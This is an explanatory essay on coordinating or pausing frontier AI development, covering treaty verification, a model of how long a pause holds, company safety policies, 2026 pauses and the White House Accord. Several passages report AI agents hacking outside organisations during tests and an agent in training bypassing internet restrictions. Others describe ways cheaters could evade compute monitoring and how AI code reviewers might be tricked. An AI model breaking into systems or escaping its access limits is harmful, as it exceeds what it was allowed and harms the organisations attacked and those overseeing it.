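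Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the Baruch Plan is in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how decision-makers formed beliefs and responded to events, rather than treating the result as the main evidence. Cases studied this way can show how a particular obstacle works, but they are poor evidence of how often it decides the outcome.

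Rendall and colleagues think that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research face some of the same obstacles as the plans of 1946. Rivalry over AI could also be harder to contain than nuclear rivalry. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a state can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious point at which further advances matter less. The superpowers could both retaliate in this way before they agreed to limit their missiles, but AI rivals might never reach a comparable point.

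## Technical studies of how an AI agreement would be checked

Past agreements did better when governments could detect cheating. To check an AI agreement, inspectors would have to watch chips, the work the chips do, and people. Only part of that work grows with the number of AI projects. If two American companies merged and kept their data centres, inspectors would still visit the same buildings and count the same chips, but they would deal with one fewer codebase and one fewer management team.

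Judging by the methods that researchers have proposed, each task would grow with something different:

| Task | What makes it bigger |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and preventing their removal | More data centres |
| Tracking new chips | More chip factories |
| Checking what the chips are doing | More chips, and more kinds of work |
| Reviewing code and interviewing staff | More projects and researchers |
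| Searching for secret projects | More chips that nobody has accounted for |

Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many organisations can use chips in a few monitored buildings, as cloud customers already do. Ten projects in three data centres may therefore be easier to inspect than two projects spread across thirty. A project in a new country complicates inspection more, because another government has to let the inspectors in.

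### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart work at MIRI, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence and so has a reason to be optimistic about inspection. But they assume that inspectors would face a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they concede that most of the methods they list need years of work.

Counting chips is an exception, since inspectors could start soon with existing technology. Each country would declare where its AI chips are. Inspectors would visit, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras. A registry would record every sale or move.

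Sampling works well against large thefts. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly removed 1 per cent of them, inspectors who check for 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. They would need to check hardly any more if the same share were missing from a data centre ten times as large. But for the same chance of detecting the loss of 16 chips from the original 100,000, they would have to check for about 17,000. Cameras and jointly monitored exits, which Scher and Thiergart also recommend, work better against small thefts.

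New AI chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track each one from the factory to its data centre, but no central authority has kept track of the millions already in use. Looking for secret data centres is less reliable than tracking chips, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and those with AI chips look much like the rest.

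Chips could also report their own location. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. Anyone who extracts the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself can defeat this check by making another chip answer in its place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to resist a government were at least two years away. They estimated that a tamper-proof box for existing chips would take one or two years to develop and another year to make and fit.

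### Checking what the chips are doing

An agreement would probably limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. To show it has kept to the limit, a data centre's operator could record every job the chips run. Inspectors would then rerun parts of some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, those hours of chip time are accounted for, and the operator has to show the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run.

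Repeating a job requires its code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Ideally, the trusted data centre would report only whether the record was accurate, but both sides would have to be sure it revealed nothing else.

Inspectors can learn less from measurements taken outside the chips. Training a model and running it can draw power in different patterns, but a cheat could disguise training by making it, say, 20 per cent slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code once, record how much power the approved job uses, and then check only that later power use matches.

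They are more hopeful about limiting communication between chips. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange is about 200 gigabytes, while a thousand words of text take up only a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. The method requires no access to code and only minor changes to existing equipment. However, developers may find ways to train with less communication, and the slow connections could also block permitted uses such as video.

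### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put these methods into a draft treaty. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think developers are not on track to learn how to control it in time. The main limits are:

| Activity | Rule |
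|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² | Allowed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Only in a monitored building |

The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have banned its training.

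Such low limits make some of the checks harder. If an H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 560,000 hours of chip time. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could finish it in under six hours. The run would use only 0.06 per cent of the data centre's chip time over a year, so job records would have to account for almost all of that time.

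Slow connections would not be enough either, because a single group of 128 chips could finish the 10²⁴-operation run in six months. The same group would need 50 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. The 16 chips that anyone could keep unmonitored would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It exempts specialised AI such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's governing council, which could later admit others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is concerned enough to sign yet, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

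### Could two powers restrain everyone else?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They claim that a determined coalition led by the two countries could persuade nearly all other states to join and could suppress dangerous development in the rest. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI. It would deny chips to non-members, impose sanctions on them, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

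The concentration of chip-making supports this claim, but it also means that an agreement would need perhaps five or six governments rather than two. The most important factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, and the machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands. Those governments would probably cooperate if the United States and China both insisted, though the US-Chinese dispute over Taiwan could make this harder.

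The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that a deal between two powers would be enough. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, they argue that too many countries and companies have significant AI capabilities. They also note that American chip restrictions did not stop DeepSeek from building competitive models. But China had a strong incentive to evade those restrictions, whereas under MIRI's draft it would help enforce chip restrictions.

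The coalition would find it harder to stop a country that already has the chips. With 10,000 H100s, a non-member could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in under three days, and export controls would come too late. The coalition would have to rely on pressure or force. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with huge advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the United States and China could pressure Russia or India but could not safely invade either country.

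Four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it, and Scher and colleagues say that an AI agreement could not allow even one such exception. By that standard, the coalition would have to do better than the nuclear powers did. Scher and colleagues give reasons to hope that it could, but no example of a coalition that has.

### Falling compute needs and open weights

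Even perfect control of chips would not preserve the limits if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given level of capability takes a third as many operations each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years, which 16 H100s could do in five months. In a little over four years it would take 10²², and the draft would no longer require anyone to approve or monitor the training.

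Once people have copied a model with open weights, neither inspectors nor anyone else can recall it. Anyone who downloads the model avoids the large training run that would have exposed them to inspectors. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so many chip owners could run one without being monitored.

The best open-weight models are behind the frontier, so they might do only limited damage to an agreement signed now. The damage would be much greater if someone had already released a model that could do AI research by itself. The agreement would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues expect would require more invasive inspection.

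The number of projects matters here because one release is enough to put a model's weights beyond control, and any developer that publishes its weights could make that release. The four leading Chinese projects all publish theirs. Their government could forbid this, but a ban would work only on models whose weights had not yet been published.

### Research that needs few chips

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) studies how governments could check compliance with a ban on research. Scher cites an analysis of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those algorithms took fewer than eight H100s or equivalent chips to develop, and MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of fewer than eight such chips.

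However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster. Inspectors could look there for methods unknown when the agreement began, unless the project had its own large secret data centre.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects because of their reports, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers' families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as chemical weapons inspectors are allowed to interview staff. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few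 enough for the authorities to keep track of most of them.

Whistleblowers are most useful for detecting large projects. If each member of a secret project had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project of 1,000 people would have a 63 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and a project of 100 people about 10 per cent. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people who might report them.

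For declared projects, Scher suggests resident auditors, like those at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI systems that read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations. The number of projects affects these checks most directly, because each project has its own code and staff. Automated review could keep the extra cost low, but inspectors would have to be sure that the AI saw all the code and that nobody could trick it.

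Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress in algorithms slowed in proportion, the hundredfold fall in compute needs would take about 42 years at 10 per cent effort, instead of four. This estimate is speculative, and it would be far too optimistic if AI could do the research itself. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research, because a project would then need only chips. A research ban is therefore much easier to verify before AI can automate research than afterwards.

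### What inspection gives away

Inspection can also give the inspecting side a military advantage, a risk that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control so rare. Each side must see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it gains such an advantage. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that checking limits on AI would reveal too much whatever the political conditions. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other forces. But armies and businesses use much the same AI for many purposes, so an inspector who examined the algorithms and training data could learn about both. Vaynman and Volpe suggest instead that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware.

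That might make some weapons easier to limit, but it would do little about a fast takeoff, which could begin in a civilian laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is also much stronger against some inspections than others. Counting chips reveals how much compute a country has and where, which could help an attacker choose targets, but it doesn't reveal how anyone's AI works. Inspectors could also check that connections between groups of chips are slow without seeing any code. The objection applies far more to a ban on research, because inspectors would have to look at the research itself.

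Private ownership probably makes the problem worse in one respect. A government laboratory mainly has to hide its work from foreign powers, while a company also has to hide it from competitors in its own country. If the same inspectors visited five companies, each would have to trust them not to leak its secrets to the other four, and each new competitor would add another company that could benefit from a leak.

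But companies may also be easier to watch, because they sell their products, publish some of their research and advertise their successes to investors. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial developers to keep major advances fairly public, although they warn that a government could hide military work behind them. If governments took over all the leading projects, there would be fewer commercial secrets to protect but probably much more military secrecy. Chemical companies accepted inspection once they had rules to protect their data, so commercial secrecy may be the easier problem to solve.

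### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how quickly inspectors would need to catch a breakout. In its scenario, two countries agree to pause frontier AI when the follower is six months behind the leader, and the follower then secretly resumes work. The leader's response window is the time before the follower catches up, minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

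In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower starts at 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. Copying is proportional to the remaining gap, so halfway there it adds only 0.4. If a is the follower's own speed, G the gap and δ the share of the gap that copying closes each month, then:

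catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

With a = 0.2, G = 6 and δ = 0.8/6, this comes to 12.1 months.

The response window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. Compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's racing model, so a follower that waits a year before cheating can do its own research faster and then catches up in 8.6 months, although the visible gap hasn't changed. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

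Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races ahead. If a cheat is caught in time, both race and get 1.0. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of getting caught, p, satisfies:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32 per cent. With a shorter response window, inspectors have to work faster to reach that figure, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is how much more it gains from a joint pause than from a race. At Gan's prices, reaching 32 per cent costs more than that if the window is shorter than 6.9 months.

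| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Does the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No, racing pays 1.0 |

The planned 36-month pause can hold until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold until month 31.8, when too little time remains for the follower to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause. If a restart takes two months, the pause can hold only until month 10.9. With the original figures, a five-year pause like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would fail long before its planned end.

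### How much the dates depend on assumptions

The inputs to this two-country game are assumptions, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat, although the leader in the example would still finish the takeoff first if it restarted on schedule.

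In this game, the level of monitoring that deters a breakout would still let 68 per cent of attempts succeed. To reduce that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that feared an irrational or desperate rival would find this hard to accept.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring takes and leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If a government gave the exposure of its secrets as much weight as the cost of inspections, the total would double, and by Gan's figures it would not sign.

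Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such rivals never reach an agreement at the original price of monitoring, and although they can at half that price, by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months. Parity may make governments more willing to negotiate, but here it also makes their agreement more fragile.

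The length of the takeoff hardly changes the result. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the pause can hold until month 19.1. But Gan keeps the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at 12 months in both cases. A faster takeoff would threaten the agreement more if it shortened the catch-up time or made a brief lead decisive.

The response window shrinks in this model only because compute keeps growing. If the agreement also froze each country's stock of chips, the catch-up time would stop falling, though in reality better algorithms could still shorten it. MIRI's draft requires new chips to be tracked but doesn't stop their production. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in place could allow a quick breakout. They think a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Dismantling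 them would greatly lengthen the response window but also destroy the AI services that the draft is meant to preserve.

### More than two countries

Gan models only two countries, so extending the result to more is an inference. If each country insists on inspecting all the others itself, its monitoring costs double with three countries, because it has two others to inspect instead of one, and quadruple with five. In Gan's example, doubling these costs is enough to prevent a pause if each country's gain from the agreement stays the same.

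If countries shared an inspectorate, adding a third country would not raise the cost to each, because there would be three programmes to inspect but also three budgets to pay for the inspections. How much a third country adds to the cost therefore depends on whether governments trust the same inspectors. MIRI's draft has a common technical body but also supports separate checks by the United States and China, which suggests that its designers don't expect complete trust.

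Even a shared inspectorate would have to work fast enough to catch the country that could break out of the agreement fastest. Adding a country close to the leader could make the whole agreement more expensive, though adding one far behind might change little.

More companies in the same two countries could also shorten the response window if they made secrets harder to keep. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If a company released the weights of the leader's best model, the follower could download them and close most of the gap.

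## How AI companies have responded to one another's restraint

Governments have not yet agreed to pause AI development, so the best real-world evidence on restraint comes from companies. Several have stated in writing how they would respond to a careless rival. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their work while competitors were releasing new models.

### Rivals in company safety policies

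Many AI companies have a safety framework, a document that describes how dangerous their models could become and what precautions they will take at each stage. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

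Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But in a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

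Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. The company blamed a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

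Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, the policy recommends that every developer be able to show that even the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic's own commitments are weaker. It promises to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all its critical development work, and publish a risk report that an outsider has reviewed.

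An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. "Highly capable" here means able to speed up AI research by roughly that much.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay for as long as it takes to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
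| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To be at least as safe as those rivals, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when one careless rival is close behind. Each new competitor also makes the first two situations less likely, just as each new party to an agreement makes it less likely that all will comply. More AI projects can therefore directly weaken a company's commitment to restraint.

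Anthropic's position resembles that of a player in a trust dilemma. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not oblige it to do so.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. One reason for concern is that the people who would benefit from the adjustment also decide on it. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects safety recommendations,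 and a committee of its board oversees those decisions.

OpenAI had made a much more cooperative promise in its 2018 charter. If a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, that certain safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It said that its own adoption of those safeguards may depend on what the other developers do.

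### When a rival's risk excuses your own

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on comparing the risk a company adds with the risk its rivals have already created. How strong this argument is depends on the kind of risk.

If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness adds little danger. But the risk of losing control of an AI system mostly adds up. If a rival's system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a second company adds a system with an independent 10 per cent chance, the combined risk rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The second company adds half the risk it would have added without the rival, but 5 percentage points is still an enormous risk to impose on everyone.

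Anthropic makes it somewhat harder for itself to cite the risk posed by a rival as a reason to go ahead. If it relies on this argument, it has to publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and a separate body of trustees both have to approve the risk report.

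### Pauses and releases in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, Meta made its announcement on 5 August, and on 18 September Google disclosed three break-ins from the previous May.

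OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

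OpenAI paused training again in September 2026, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

| Date, 2026 | Held back | Released or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls | |
| 10 August | | Meta: Muse Glimmer |
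| 12 August | | xAI: Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | OpenAI reveals its two-week training pause | |
| 21 August | | DeepSeek: experimental V4 Flash |
| 31 August | Anthropic reveals its pauses in training and testing | |
| 1 September | | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 2 September | | Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 3 September | | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
| 15 September | Meta's Mark Zuckerberg cites an earlier delay to its Muse model | |
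| 22 September | | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 22 September | | Xiaomi: MiMo-V2.6 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses most other work on its most capable models | |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |

The dates for the other companies come from news reports: the Hindustan Times on Muse Glimmer, 9to5Mac on Grok and Fable, Bloomberg on DeepSeek, iClarified on Gemini 3.8 Flash, ETV Bharat on Zuckerberg, SiliconANGLE on Xiaomi, and 9to5Google on Argon. Reuters reported the August pause in work on Astra.

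The pauses didn't halt the industry. Five other companies released or announced six models between 10 August and 30 September. Most of these releases probably reflect earlier decisions, since a company usually finishes training a model well before releasing it, so they don't show that the companies ignored OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and xAI released their models before OpenAI had revealed its two-week pause, and Google announced Argon only two days after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

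OpenAI and Anthropic also continued to release models, because their pauses mostly applied to training and testing. And some releases were bound to fall close together. There were nine in 52 days, so an average two-week period would contain two or three even if no company was responding to the others.

It would be hard to prove that one company's pause had persuaded another to slow down, because after the summer's break-ins several companies had their own reasons to be careful, including possible legal liability. Meta delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, and it might have done so regardless of what OpenAI did.

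Companies' internal schedules would be better evidence, because they would show whether a rival brought forward or postponed a training run after learning of a pause. Without them, the events of summer 2026 cannot show whether rivals follow a cautious company, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect, or ignore a slight slowdown, as in Gan's main case.

### The call to pace the frontier

Employees at AI companies supported pacing AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which linked to the letter's website and argued that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. He said he had changed his mind about the need to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement)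 and because he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
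3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step of the plan without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but proposed no specific policy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

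The part of the plan that spread quickly did not require anyone to slow down, and safety frameworks had spread in a similar way. Amodei thinks that companies copy good practices partly to attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it, and a company can usually adopt a practice that attracts staff much more easily than it can give up months of progress.

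Governments reacted less favorably. Alberto recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and make American models harder to copy. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably read the plan as an invitation for China to slow down while remaining behind.

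The plan also depends more on China than its order of steps suggests. Amodei hoped that slowing down could give safety researchers an extra year or two. In November he put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If American companies reached each stage a year later and Chinese companies kept to their original pace, the American lead would disappear. Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat because they would have less to copy, but American companies could hardly take two extra years and stay ahead without Chinese restraint or a wider initial lead.

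### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and the other five are the leading American AI projects. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended but did not sign.

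Each company undertook to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical risks;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. But the accord does not limit the speed of development, and Gan's model predicts that companies would race as fast as before. The accord also sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". In principle, American regulators could accuse a company of deceiving the public if it broke such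 a promise, but they would have to show that it had misled people about something important.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could choose a strict auditor and another a lenient one, so a rival would learn little from knowing that both had passed.

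No Chinese company signed the accord, and neither did Mistral. Their absence matters less for internal controls than it would for a limit on speed, because internal controls can prevent accidents whatever other companies do. The accord shows that five American competitors can agree quickly when the government brings them together and the terms are undemanding, but it is much weaker evidence that they could agree to slow down.

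### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

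A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the six to 12 months that Amodei thinks separate the United States from China. It is therefore much riskier for Anthropic's position among American companies than for America's position against China.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait would slow a fast takeoff much more than it would slow gradual progress. If each new model did the research for the next and a generation took 26 weeks, a two-week wait would reduce the number of generations a year by 7 per cent. If a generation took two weeks, the wait would halve the number. Anthropic could not complete more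 than about 26 generations a year, however quickly the research went. A rival without such a wait could exceed that limit, so the rule would slow Anthropic most during a fast takeoff, when falling behind would matter most.

In the same essay, Amodei called for a law that would bind every frontier company. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development. It would also let regulators block training as well as commercial releases. He still rejected a complete pause, mainly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

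Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that the company hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns about $200 million a year from a company may be reluctant to annoy it. Rivals would then have less reason to believe the evaluator's reports, and credible reports are the main benefit of embedded evaluators for diplomacy.

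### What competition law allows

Competition law makes it risky for companies to promise one another that they will slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost always treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, and they judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint limit on the size of training runs, or a joint delay in releasing models, could look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

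A company could not defend the agreement just by arguing that it made people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, so judges could not accept the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

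Competition authorities have good reason to distrust joint delays. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. European law explicitly prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit technical development, unless the agreement meets strict conditions for exemption. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The alleged or proven delays in these cases harmed the public. Supporters of AI pacing believe that a delay would protect the public, but a court would still have to decide whether to accept that argument.

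OpenAI and Anthropic could each pause without breaking antitrust law because each decided alone. Competitors can also jointly ask for regulation, report incidents and develop safety standards, as long as they do not use the process to suppress competition. But they cannot safely promise to slow down if a rival does the same, which is the promise they need in a trust dilemma. Even a public invitation that no rival accepts could be a legal problem, because American regulators sometimes treat an invitation to collude as unlawful in itself.

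Amodei's preferred solution is regulation that covers every American frontier company. A legal limit would not depend on an agreement between companies, and it would bind even those that preferred to race, which an exemption from competition law could not do.

American law already offers companies other ways to reduce the legal risk of cooperating. They can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer would not stop customers or competitors from suing for three times their losses. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against competition claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. Congress could also write a specific exemption for AI safety. The White House Accord provides none of this protection, since the president's signature does not by itself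 make an agreement lawful.

An antitrust exemption could easily be too broad. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that protected Anthropic and other established companies, because small competitors could not afford to comply with the rules. That risk is serious if the exemption lets companies discuss prices or decide who may enter the market, but smaller if a regulator sets the limits and applies them only to the largest training runs. In its safety policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, though it would have less reason to insist on this if one of them became a competitive threat.

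### Are rivals just an excuse?

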